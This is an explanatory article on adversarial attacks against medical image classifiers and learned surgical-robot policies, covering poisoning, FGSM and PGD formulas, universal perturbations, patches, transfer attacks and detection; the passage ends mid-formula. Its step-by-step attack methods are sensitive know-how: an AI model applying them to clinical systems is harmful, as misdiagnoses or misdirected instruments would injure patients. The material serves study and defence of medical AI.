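# Adversarial attacks on medical AI and surgical robots

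## What does it mean to feed false data to a surgical robot?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning system err by giving it false data. The subject grew out of computer vision, where researchers found that changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice could make a program misidentify an object it had previously recognised. Medicine has since adopted similar programs. Some read scans, and their errors can delay a diagnosis. Others, still in laboratories, move surgical instruments and could injure a patient if they err.

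Zac Amos, an editor at the technology magazine ReHack, wrote in *Is AI Ready for Surgery?*, published by the security company Adversa AI in July 2022, that adversarial attacks work "by introducing false data into the AI model". He wrote that they could make a self-driving car drive in the wrong lane, and that in a surgical robot they "could teach the device to target healthy tissue" or to slice an artery.

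Amos describes no experiment in which false data taught a surgical robot the wrong target. He turns next to diagnosis, where changing a few pixels in a medical image can alter a model's result. That effect is real, but in the usual demonstrations the altered images go to a model that has finished training, so it learns nothing from them. Amos also mentions students at the University of Washington who hacked a remotely operated surgical robot in 2015, which he rightly treats as a matter of ordinary computer security. Neither example shows that anyone can teach a robot the wrong target.

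### Training and use

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. An image enters as a grid of brightness values. The first layer multiplies those values by weights, adds them up, applies a simple rule (for instance, turning negative sums into zero) and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. The last layer's results are the output.

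A training program sets the network's weights automatically. It feeds the network examples with known answers, measures the error in each output, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. After many thousands of rounds, the engineers freeze the weights and begin using the network, a stage called inference.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, lay out both stages for a surgical robot. An expert steers the robot from a console while a computer records pairs: what the robot's sensors registered, and what the expert did next. Training then looks for weights, written θ, with which the network reproduces the expert's movements. The result is a policy, a model that turns sensor readings into the robot's next movement:

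movement = π(image, joint readings; θ)

An attacker can corrupt this formula in two places. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the recorded demonstrations, which changes θ and makes the finished policy faulty even when the camera delivers a perfect picture. Only this kind of attack can properly be said to "teach" the robot. In an inference-time attack, the attacker leaves θ alone and adds a small change, called a perturbation, to the image while the robot is working. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the same policy gives its normal output again once the perturbation is removed.

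What an attack can do also depends on the model's output. A classifier returns a score for each of a few labels, such as "benign" and "malignant". A segmentation model labels every pixel in an image, for example as gallbladder or duct. These outputs can cause harm only if a person or another program acts on them. A policy, by contrast, outputs the robot's movements. The policies that Jin and colleagues trained take in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers, together with the joint readings of one robot arm. They output each movement as seven numbers: three for the arm, three for the wrist and one for the jaw of the gripper. None of these numbers stands for "healthy" or "diseased". Anything the policy has learned about tissue is in its weights, which makes "targeting healthy tissue" harder to define for this kind of robot than it sounds.

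### The path from camera to instrument

In a robot-assisted operation, a camera films the inside of the body and a video link carries the picture to a console, where the surgeon watches it and moves a pair of handles. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (Zhang, Afroze and colleagues, 2026) traces the signal from the console through the RAVEN II, an open research robot. The console sends the desired position of the instrument to a control computer, which works out the joint angles needed to reach it, runs safety checks and sends torques to the motors. Sensors on the joints then report the arm's actual position, and the computer corrects any difference from the desired one. The stream of reported positions and torques is the robot's telemetry.

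In some surgical robots, software interprets the camera images before they reach whoever or whatever decides on the movement. Older automated systems keep perception, planning and control separate, with explicit rules for passing from one step to the next. *AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026) gives the example of a robot by Murali and colleagues for debridement, the removal of dead tissue from a wound. It recognised tissue fragments by a colour threshold that engineers had set by hand, so an engineer who suspects a false image can check what the threshold picked out. An end-to-end policy maps images directly to movements, which leaves no such intermediate step to inspect.

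False data can enter at four places along this path, and the effect differs according to who is in control.

| Entry point | A surgeon steers | A learned policy steers |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No effect on the movement, because no learned model produces it | The policy itself is faulty |
| Live images | The surgeon may misjudge the scene, if the change deceives a human eye | The policy computes its movement from a false picture |
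| Commands | The instrument departs from the surgeon's order, in the surgeon's view | The instrument departs from the policy's output |
| Telemetry | The controller corrects an error that does not exist; the surgeon may see the drift | Controller and policy both work from a false position |

The right-hand column is more dangerous mainly because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a fully autonomous robot acts directly on its telemetry, with no surgeon present to catch what an automatic monitor misses.

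A laboratory accident shows how false position data can affect a machine, although no attacker was involved. According to NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation* (October 2026), which relies on a post by the experimenter, Gabriel Ocana-Santero, an AI agent was controlling a motorised injection rig over a mouse's brain. People had moved the rig by hand during a pause, so the controller's record of its position was wrong. The next target came out at 34 mm on an axis with a range of 30 mm, and the safety check blocked the movement. The error was easy to catch because it was so large. A range check would presumably have passed a target that was wrong by 2 mm but still within range.

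Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate which change to the input will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks them and has to probe the model from outside or practise on a substitute. Jin and colleagues assume white-box access, including the weights and, for some attacks, the live camera image. Their attacker can alter the video but not the commands. Results obtained this way measure how fragile a policy is, but not how likely an outsider is to gain that access.

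### How autonomous surgical robots are

The da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical, is teleoperated, meaning a surgeon controls it from a console throughout the procedure. According to figures cited by Jin and colleagues, hospitals had over 11,000 of these systems by the end of 2025, and surgeons had performed more than 20 million procedures with them. The left-hand column of the table therefore applies to nearly all robotic surgery that patients undergo.

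The most recent systematic count is consistent with this. For *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched the US Food and Drug Administration's databases up to December 2023 and found 49 cleared robots. They placed 42 at Level 1, where the surgeon is in continuous control, and 4 at Level 2, where the robot can carry out preprogrammed actions for a particular task. Three reached Level 3, where the robot generates a plan for the individual patient: one mills bone for joint replacements, one positions needles for prostate biopsies and one harvests hair follicles. None reached Level 4 or 5, where robots conduct whole procedures with little or no human involvement. The count omits everything cleared in the almost three years since, but *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, an August 2026 review, still relies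 on it.

*Surgery 4.0*, also from August 2026, uses a different scale and puts laser eye surgery, robotic bone milling and radiosurgery, all already used on patients, at level 4. The disagreement is more about what counts as autonomy than about facts, since in each case the machine carries out a sequence that clinicians have planned and approved in advance and then supervise. When a robot is fed false data, its grade matters less than whether a trained model chooses its movements.

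Lee and colleagues surveyed 49 robots and found machine learning in the FDA records of only two. In those two, machine learning was limited to aligning the robot's map with the patient, steering the camera and taking measurements. The robot on the list that comes closest to using machine learning to choose tissue is ARTAS iX, which transplants hair. Its maker advertises artificial intelligence that tracks individual follicles, though the FDA summary does not mention it.

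Laboratories have gone much further. In *SRT-H*, published in Science Robotics in July 2025, Kim, Chen and colleagues trained a robot to carry out steps of a gallbladder removal without a surgeon at the controls. A planner gives instructions in ordinary language, including corrections when something goes wrong, and a lower-level policy turns each instruction into movement. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* describes a sequence of 17 tasks, including finding and gripping the right ducts and arteries, placing clips and cutting with scissors. The robot succeeded on all eight gallbladders. The organs were ex vivo (outside a living body), though some accounts describe a "lifelike patient". Kim and colleagues claim "step-level autonomy", not that the robot can conduct an operation.

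*The surgeon's third hand* (2025), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), reports that a robot trained in simulation pulled tissue aside and picked up gauze in live animals. *No Hands on Deck*, from the patent attorney firm Mewburn Ellis, reports secondhand that Shanghai MedBot's Toumai robot removed a live pig's gallbladder and completed 88% of the steps on the first attempt. The company has no approval to use the system on people.

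Jin and colleagues wrote in 2026 that learned policies were not yet in clinical use. Two events this year don't contradict that. In July, a team at the University of California San Diego reported gallbladder surgery with humanoid robots, but people steered the robots and the trial was preclinical, according to the university's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*. In the mouse experiment, a human surgeon opened the skull and a veterinarian approved every irreversible step.

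The nearer prospect is "augmented dexterity", a term Ken Goldberg and Gary Guthart introduced in 2024. The robot takes over a repetitive subtask, such as suturing, while a surgeon watches closely and can step in. Jin and colleagues call the term a more palatable substitute for "supervised autonomy". An attack on such a system would have to fool both the robot's control policy and the surgeon, or else act faster than the surgeon can respond.

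### Three routes to healthy tissue

A robot could harm healthy tissue if a segmentation model labels it as tumour and the treatment plan follows that label. The AquaBeam, one of the Level 2 robots on Lee and colleagues' list, shows how such an error could reach the patient. Its robotic waterjet removes prostate tissue according to a plan drawn up from ultrasound and camera images. The FDA records no machine learning in that device, and current robots of this class require the surgeon to review what the machine is about to do. An attack by this route would therefore work only if a person or a program accepted the wrong label.

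False data can also move the instrument off course when the plan is right. Zhang and colleagues take 1 mm as the largest clinically acceptable deviation of the instrument's tip, so even a small movement can be too much. False commands or false telemetry can cause such a deviation on any robot, and altered video might also do so on a robot with a learned policy. In what Jin and colleagues call a steering attack, the attacker chooses a shift for each joint and looks for a perturbation that pushes the policy's output in that direction. The shift specifies a direction, such as "deeper" or "further left", and any damage is to whatever tissue lies there. To hit a particular artery, the attacker would also have to know its position relative to the instrument and track both as they moved.

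The remaining possibility, and the literal meaning of Amos's sentence, is that the robot has learned the wrong target. The camera picture is genuine, the telemetry is accurate and the motors follow the policy's commands exactly, so a monitor that compares commands with movements would detect no mismatch. The fault arises in training, and it requires a robot that learns its movements from examples, which the da Vinci does not, and an attacker who can access those examples before the training run. These training sets can be small. Jin and colleagues trained their debridement policies on 80 demonstrations, so a single recording made up more than one per cent of the data.

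## How can an invisible change alter a network's output?

Slightly changing every brightness value in an image can change a network's output a great deal if the small changes all push the result the same way. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such altered inputs adversarial examples. They took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a label of their choice. In the randomly chosen examples they printed, AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich". Across 64 images, the average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals.

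### The definition

Write x for the image, y for its true label, f for the network and δ for the perturbation. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ y, while the size of δ ≤ ε

The limit ε, called the budget, is the largest change the attacker may make. Researchers usually measure a change by the largest difference in any single value in the image, so an attacker with a budget of 0.01 may alter every value by up to 0.01. Another measure is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The standard attack changes nearly every pixel very slightly, whereas Amos wrote of changing a few pixels.

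The formula leaves out the condition that a person would still give the altered image its original label. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) state this condition in words in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In an artificial task they designed, they could recompute the true label after each attack and confirm that it hadn't changed. For photographs, they followed the usual practice of relying on the change being too small to alter what the picture shows.

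### Following the gradient

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, a number called the loss (L) that is low when the network gives the true label a high score. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, shows how to change an image to increase the network's error. It has one entry for each value in the image, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Brightening a value makes the error worse if its entry is positive, and darkening it does so if the entry is negative. The calculation that trains a network also produces the gradient in a single backward pass through the layers, so finding a harmful direction takes about as much computation as one training step on one image.

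Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with one line of arithmetic, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, so every value in the image moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On handwritten digits, with an ε of 0.25, the method made one network misread 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of that size is plainly visible, though people can still read the digits. On a photograph, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, a much larger classifier. Each digit image has 784 values, while the photograph had roughly 150,000. The two networks differ in many other ways, but simple arithmetic suggests that larger images need smaller changes.

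### A worked example

A simple, hypothetical tumour detector reads a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same input size as Jin and colleagues' surgical policies. With three colours per pixel, the image has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. The detector multiplies each value by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into the probability of a tumour. A clean image of healthy tissue scores −2, which gives a probability of 12%.

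Suppose that the weights have an average absolute size of 0.001. The attacker adds 4/255 to each value with a positive weight and subtracts 4/255 from each value with a negative one. Every change now raises the score, on average by less than two hundred-thousandths. There are 150,528 of them:

(4/255) × 0.001 × 150,528 = 2.36

The score rises from −2 to 0.36 and the probability from 12% to 59%. If the detector reports a tumour above 50%, it now reports one in healthy tissue. A budget of 3/255 would have raised the probability only to 44%, while 8/255 would have raised it to 94%.

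Now let the attacker toss a coin for each value and add or subtract 4/255 accordingly. Each change is as large as before, but about half of them push the score up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. If the weights are all of similar size, what remains typically grows with the square root of the number of values:

(4/255) × 0.001 × √150,528 = 0.006

That moves the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even if each coin-toss change were a full 1, the whole range from black to white, the score would typically shift by only 0.39. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. For an image with this many pixels, the chosen direction is 388 times as effective as a typical random one.

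The example slightly overstates the attacker's effect, because a value that is already 0 cannot go lower. On a scan with a large black background, some of the 2.36 would be lost. But real networks show the same contrast between deliberate changes and random noise. Szegedy and colleagues reduced one small digit-reading network's accuracy to zero with changes averaging 0.058. Random noise of 0.1 caused it no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. A surgical robot's good performance with a grainy camera is therefore very weak evidence of how it would perform under attack.

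### Repeated steps and chosen labels

For the tumour detector, FGSM finds the worst change that the budget allows, because the effect of each value on the score is constant. In a deep network that effect varies, so the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide a short distance away, and a single large step can overshoot.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a network's resistance:

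x(next) = Π[x(now) + α · sign(∇L)]

Here α is the size of one step, smaller than ε, and Π is the projection. If a step moves a pixel value more than ε from its original, the projection resets it to that limit. The final image therefore stays within the same limit as an FGSM image, but the attacker has had many chances to adjust the changes.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at almost the same loss every time, but the perturbations they found were very different. An image therefore has many separate adversarial examples within the budget, all about equally harmful. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, though they could not rule out rare, more damaging changes that their runs had missed. On medical images, according to *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), FGSM,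 which takes a single step, succeeded in 91.5% of cases on average, and the methods that take repeated steps succeeded in at least 97.7%.

All of these attacks are untargeted, meaning any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t and requires f(x + δ) = t. The method is nearly the same, except that the attacker computes the loss for t instead of the true label and changes the image to lower it. Szegedy and colleagues' ostrich examples were targeted. The distinction disappears for a detector with only two labels, but it matters for a model that labels several organs, where confusing an artery with a duct may be worse than confusing either with fat. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) gives theoretical arguments that, for inputs with many values, forcing a particular label takes only slightly more distortion than forcing any error. A robot policy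 has no labels, so an attack on its movements needs a different measure of success.

### One pattern for every image, and patches

FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for each image, which is inconvenient for an attacker targeting live video. An attacker could avoid this with the tumour detector, because its worst perturbation depends only on the signs of its weights, so the same pattern raises the score of every image. But in a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, and there was no obvious reason to expect one pattern to work for most images.

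*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that, for the leading image classifiers of the time, a single pattern could change the label of almost any image. Such a pattern, called a universal perturbation, is a δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for almost all images x, where f is the classifier. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a survey, describes one way to build it. The attacker goes through a set of sample images and, wherever the current pattern fails to change the label, adds the smallest correction that does. The result also works on images outside the sample and, to a considerable extent, on other networks. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that the boundaries between labels near different images face in a small number of shared directions, so a push along those directions crosses many boundaries at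 once.

A patch is another kind of universal pattern, but a visible one. The attacker changes only a small area, but can change it as much as they like. In the tumour detector, a patch of 40 by 40 pixels covers about 3% of the picture and contains 4,800 values. If the attacker shifts each value by an average of 0.5 in the harmful direction, the score rises by 2.4, about as much as it rose after the invisible change to the whole image. The advantage of a patch is that it can be a physical object in front of the camera. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) mentions printed stickers that Brown and colleagues used to fool a classifier. A person can see a sticker but may mistake it for a label or a stain.

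### Attacks without the model's weights

The gradient depends on the weights, which a manufacturer would normally keep secret. A black-box attacker can instead train or obtain a substitute model for the same task, compute the perturbation using that model's weights, and apply it to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines this kind of attack strictly: the attacker must have no contact with the target while preparing the altered image.

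Surprisingly, such examples often transfer from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues saw this from the start, even between networks trained on entirely separate data, but the rates varied widely. Examples made for one small digit-reading network misled a similar network only 6.6% of the time, and the rate in the other direction was 20.3%. They had looked for the smallest change that would fool the first network, which left little margin for fooling a second.

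Later attacks use the whole perturbation budget and transfer better. In the medical comparison in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, individual methods succeeded on unseen models in 80.5% to 81.4% of cases. The repeated-step methods no longer outperformed FGSM, probably because their extra steps exploit details specific to the substitute. Computing the perturbation on several substitutes together raised the success rate to 92.3%. Among vision transformers, a widely used family of image models, examples transferred in 91% to 93% of cases, whereas ResNet50, an older design, was fooled in 72% to 74%.

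An attacker who can send images to the target and read its scores can also estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time and seeing how the score moves. For the tumour detector, this would take about 150,000 queries per gradient, so practical methods change many values at once and accept a rough estimate. If the target returns only a label, the attacker can use its answers to train a substitute model and then attack that. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which Papernot and colleagues did this with commercial-style prediction services and misled them with over 84% of the altered inputs.

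Attackers can combine these methods, for instance by designing a patch on a substitute model or refining a universal perturbation with queries. It helps to consider the requirements for finding a perturbation separately from those for delivering it.

| Attack | Needed to find the perturbation | Needed to deliver it |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM or PGD on a known model | The model's weights and the image itself | Ability to alter that image before the model receives it |
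| Universal perturbation | Weights of the target or a substitute, and sample images | Ability to alter the image stream, with no new calculation for each image |
| Patch | Weights of the target or a substitute, and sample images | An object in the camera's view |
| Transfer | A substitute trained for the same task | Same as for the perturbation it carries |
| Queries | The target's answers to many chosen inputs | Same as for the perturbation it carries |

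### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers can make adversarial examples at will but still disagree about why networks have them. Szegedy and colleagues described them as rare "pockets" in the space of possible images, which random noise would almost never hit. At the time, people commonly thought of neural networks as highly non-linear, as *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes, so strange behaviour in small regions of that space seemed plausible.

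Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite explanation, that linearity makes networks vulnerable. Designers build networks largely from linear parts because those are easier to train, and an attack can succeed by adding up many small terms, as in the tumour detector. If the budget is ε, the average weight m and the number of values n, the score can move by ε × m × n, which grows with the size of the image. Unlike the "pockets" idea, this explanation predicts that a single step along the gradient, which takes little computation, should usually succeed, and that wrong answers should fill broad regions. Single steps do usually succeed, and when Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction, the wrong label appeared and then persisted over a wide range.

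The linear account also predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between models, since models that learn the same task should end up with similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving two simpler models adversarial examples made for a deep network. When the deep network and a plain linear model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a strongly non-linear model, the figure was 54.3%. Linearity seems to explain much of the agreement between models, but not all of it.

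The strict form of the theory has not held up. Many networks divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. The theory assumes that an image and its altered version behave as if they lay in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they usually lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. PGD's advantage over FGSM is also evidence against the strict theory, because the extra steps would gain nothing in a truly linear model. Tanay and Griffin argued, as summarised in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), that the boundary between two labels can tilt so that it passes close to the data. That distance would then depend on what the model has learned, and high dimension alone would not explain the weakness.

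The evidence better supports the claim about input size. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* tested it systematically and found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as the number of input values grew. It does not settle whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* instead favours the "PM dimension", a quantity that tracks robustness more directly than the number of pixels does and can be reduced by changing the training method.

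Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, shifted attention from the network to the data. They define a feature as anything measurable in an image, such as the outline of a mass or a faint texture. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature g is useful if y·g(x) is positive on average across images x, so it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network will rely on both kinds, and an attacker can reverse the non-robust ones without a person noticing.

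If this is right, adversarial perturbations should contain real information about the label they produce. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each training picture until an ordinary classifier gave it a randomly chosen wrong label, then relabelled the picture to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled a cat, so the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on this collection correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally.

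Ilyas and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment to address the possibility that traces of visible features had leaked into the new labels. They replaced each category with a fixed wrong one, so that every dog was labelled a cat, for example. Visible features now pointed consistently to the wrong answer, and any network that relied on them would do badly on normal pictures. The new network still scored 43.7%. The theory also explains why adversarial examples transfer between models, since models trained on similar data should pick up the same non-robust features. Among five network designs, those that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by transferred adversarial examples.

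The relabelling test shows convincingly that non-robust features exist and that networks use them, but not that every adversarial example depends on them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, citing examples by Nakkiran from which a new network can learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) classes these separately as "adversarial bugs". *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2023 objection that non-robust features may be useful only to models trained on labelled examples, which would make the training method as responsible as the data. The paper itself examines whether such features can mislead a model when nobody has altered the image. It identifies ordinary test pictures on which robust models outperform standard ones, so the same weakness may also cause errors without an attacker.

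The most relevant follow-up for medicine, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), repeats the relabelling test on five sets of small biomedical images and finds useful nonrobust features throughout. A radiologist looking through the altered training set would see ordinary scans with the wrong diagnoses. If the finding carries over to full-size scans, two hospitals that train their own models on similar data may well share the same weakness, even if they have no code in common.

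Neither older theory describes what happens inside the network. Since 2025, several researchers have proposed superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions. ResNet-18, for example, distinguishes 1,000 categories using 512 internal numbers. The directions that stand for different features must then overlap, so that activating one feature slightly activates others. Stevinson and colleagues write the reading for feature j as its own activation plus the leakage from all the rest:

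reading of j = a(j) + Σ a(i) × overlap(i, j)

Ordinary images activate few features at a time, which keeps the leakage small. An attacker can slightly activate many features, chosen so that their leakage adds up in the same direction. Small effects also added up in the tumour detector, but here the overlaps between features determine which changes to the image are harmful.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea in small artificial networks whose overlaps they could control. The perturbations that PGD found almost exactly matched those they had predicted from the overlaps. An entirely linear network with as many internal dimensions as categories produced no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts, so linearity alone was evidently not enough to make a network vulnerable. The overlaps also governed whether attacks transferred from one network to another. When the training data forced different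 networks into the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the arrangements were free to differ.

The evidence from realistic image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues compressed the last stage of a vision transformer to two dimensions for the ten categories of CIFAR-10. The overlaps then predicted the pattern of the attacks with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, though the network was still vulnerable to attack. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause adversarial examples.

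Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, increasing superposition made the network easier to attack, and training the network to resist attacks reduced superposition. In a real classifier, ResNet18, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly, because nobody yet has a way to set the amount of superposition in such a network.

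Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. He built artificial data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and found that a model trained to resist attacks discarded exactly the 70 weak ones. Storing fewer features reduces the need to overlap them. However, he made the weak features thirty times fainter than the strong ones and scaled the attack's maximum strength to the overall size of the input, so a single attack could completely swamp any weak feature. It remains to be tested whether networks that process real images discard their non-robust features in the same way.

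## How easily are models that read medical images fooled?

Models that read medical images are vulnerable to adversarial examples, like other image models. An attacker who has a model's weights can usually reverse its answers by changing the image in ways nobody can see. Without the weights, the attacker's success varies widely, depending on how closely their substitute model resembles the target.

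### The first medical attacks

Finlayson, Chung and colleagues provided early evidence in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2019, first circulated in 2018). They built three classifiers modelled on well-known medical systems to detect diabetic retinopathy (eye damage caused by diabetes) in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. They started each classifier from a ResNet-50 network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, then trained it further on medical images.

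The researchers attacked the classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), using a budget of 0.02, and with visible patches. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that budget lets each pixel change by up to about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. For the black-box tests, they computed the change on a separately trained model of the same design. The table gives the share of correct answers.

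| Images given to the classifier | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each classifier chose between two answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time. An accuracy of zero means that the attack reversed every answer, and the classifiers' average confidence in those wrong answers was 100%.

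The last row is a control, because a patch might work simply by covering something important or by showing the classifier a piece of diseased tissue. The researchers made the control patches from the real images that each classifier had most confidently assigned to the wrong diagnosis. These patches had much less effect than the computed ones, so most of the computed patches' effect came from their pattern.

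On skin images, the black-box patch also worked far better than the invisible change, perhaps because a visible patch can alter each pixel much more. Finlayson and colleagues point out that someone could attach a patch to the camera's lens. The image would then contain the patch from the moment of capture, so a check for tampering with the file would find nothing.

The researchers built these classifiers themselves to resemble medical products, and the black-box attacker had the advantage of knowing the target's design. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), a shorter article in *Science* by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, had additional coauthors from Harvard Law School and focused on insurance fraud.

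### Newer networks

The networks have changed since 2018, but a white-box attack can still reduce their accuracy to zero. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) tested models meant for malaria screening on phones and other small devices. They used 27,558 images of red blood cells, half of which contained parasites. They compared MobileNetV3, a small network of an older type, with two vision transformers, ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny.

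To fit a large network onto a small device, engineers often use quantization, which stores the network's weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit decimals. Quantization shrank Swin-Tiny to about a quarter of its size and lowered its accuracy only from 98.01% to 97.90%. Hasan and colleagues also tested whether quantization would protect the network, since rounding might erase the effect of very small changes.

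Compression appeared to help against FGSM, a single-step attack. The compressed Swin-Tiny kept 68% accuracy, while the original fell to 15%. But PGD with 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 0.03 reduced MobileNetV3, ViT-Tiny and the compressed Swin-Tiny to 0.00%. The researchers attribute the difference to gradient masking, in which an irregular loss misleads a single-step attack but adversarial images still exist and PGD can find them. According to their protocol, they computed these perturbations on the uncompressed model and then gave the same images to the compressed one. An attacker who has the original model may therefore not need the compressed version.

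Blur had almost no effect by comparison. At the heaviest level of defocus, Swin-Tiny still classified 98.2% of the cells correctly and MobileNetV3 95.9%.

### Are scans easier to attack than photographs?

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, concluded that models that read medical images are easier to fool than those that read ordinary photographs. They used the same three kinds of medical image as Finlayson's team and found that a successful white-box attack needed a smaller change to these images.

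Researchers offer two explanations for why these models are easily fooled. The first is that some medical images contain a lot of fine biological texture, so there are more areas where a small change in brightness has a large effect on the loss, the measure of the model's error. The second, which they emphasize more, is the size of the networks. Developers usually use networks designed for large collections of photographs, which have far more adjustable weights than a narrow medical task requires. After training, the loss can then rise very steeply around each image, so a small change to the image is enough to cause a wrong answer.

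The first explanation is about the images, while the second is about how developers build the models. If the second is right, a network better matched to the task might be harder to fool. An attacker may gain little from needing smaller changes on a retina scan than on a photograph, because the changes that fool classifiers of photographs are already invisible.

Finlayson and colleagues had argued on practical grounds that medical models are especially vulnerable. Technicians take scans in fixed positions and with fixed exposures, so a perturbation doesn't have to survive changes of angle and light, as a sticker on a road sign must. Specialists also disagree about borderline cases, so a wrong result on one would not look suspicious. Both points are plausible for radiology and dermatology. The first is much weaker for surgical video, where the camera moves and instruments and smoke cross the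 view.

Ma and colleagues also found that altered medical images were easy to detect. As an image passes through a network, each layer produces a set of numbers called features. A simple detector trained on the features from the deeper layers achieved an AUC above 98% against every attack they tried. An AUC of 98% means that if one altered and one clean image are picked at random, the detector has a 98% chance of giving the altered one the higher suspicion score.

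Detectors of this type use the fact that an altered image may lie in an unusual place among the features of normal images. One method, kernel density, measures how closely the training images of the predicted class crowd around the new image. Another, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), measures how the number of neighbours grows with distance. If r(i) is the distance to the i-th nearest of n neighbours, then

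LID = −1 / average of log(r(i) / r(n))

On a flat sheet, the number of points within a given distance grows with the square of that distance, so the formula gives about 2. In ten dimensions, most neighbours lie close to the outer edge, so the ratios are close to 1 and the formula gives about 10. A detector can learn which values are normal at each layer of the network.

Ma and colleagues think detection works well because the attacks change large areas outside the diseased spot, where there should be little relevant to a medical classifier. The resulting features are unlike those of any normal scan.

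An AUC of 98% may still be too low for routine use. Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 scans, one of them altered, and sets its detector at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean scans. Staff would investigate about 500 false alarms to find at most one real attack. Ma and colleagues also tested only standard attacks, which were designed to fool the classifier and not the detector.

Later attackers can remove the clue altogether. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, designed an attack that changes only the diseased area. A segmentation model first outlines the lesion and produces a mask M, which is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it. The altered image is then

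x' = x + M · δ

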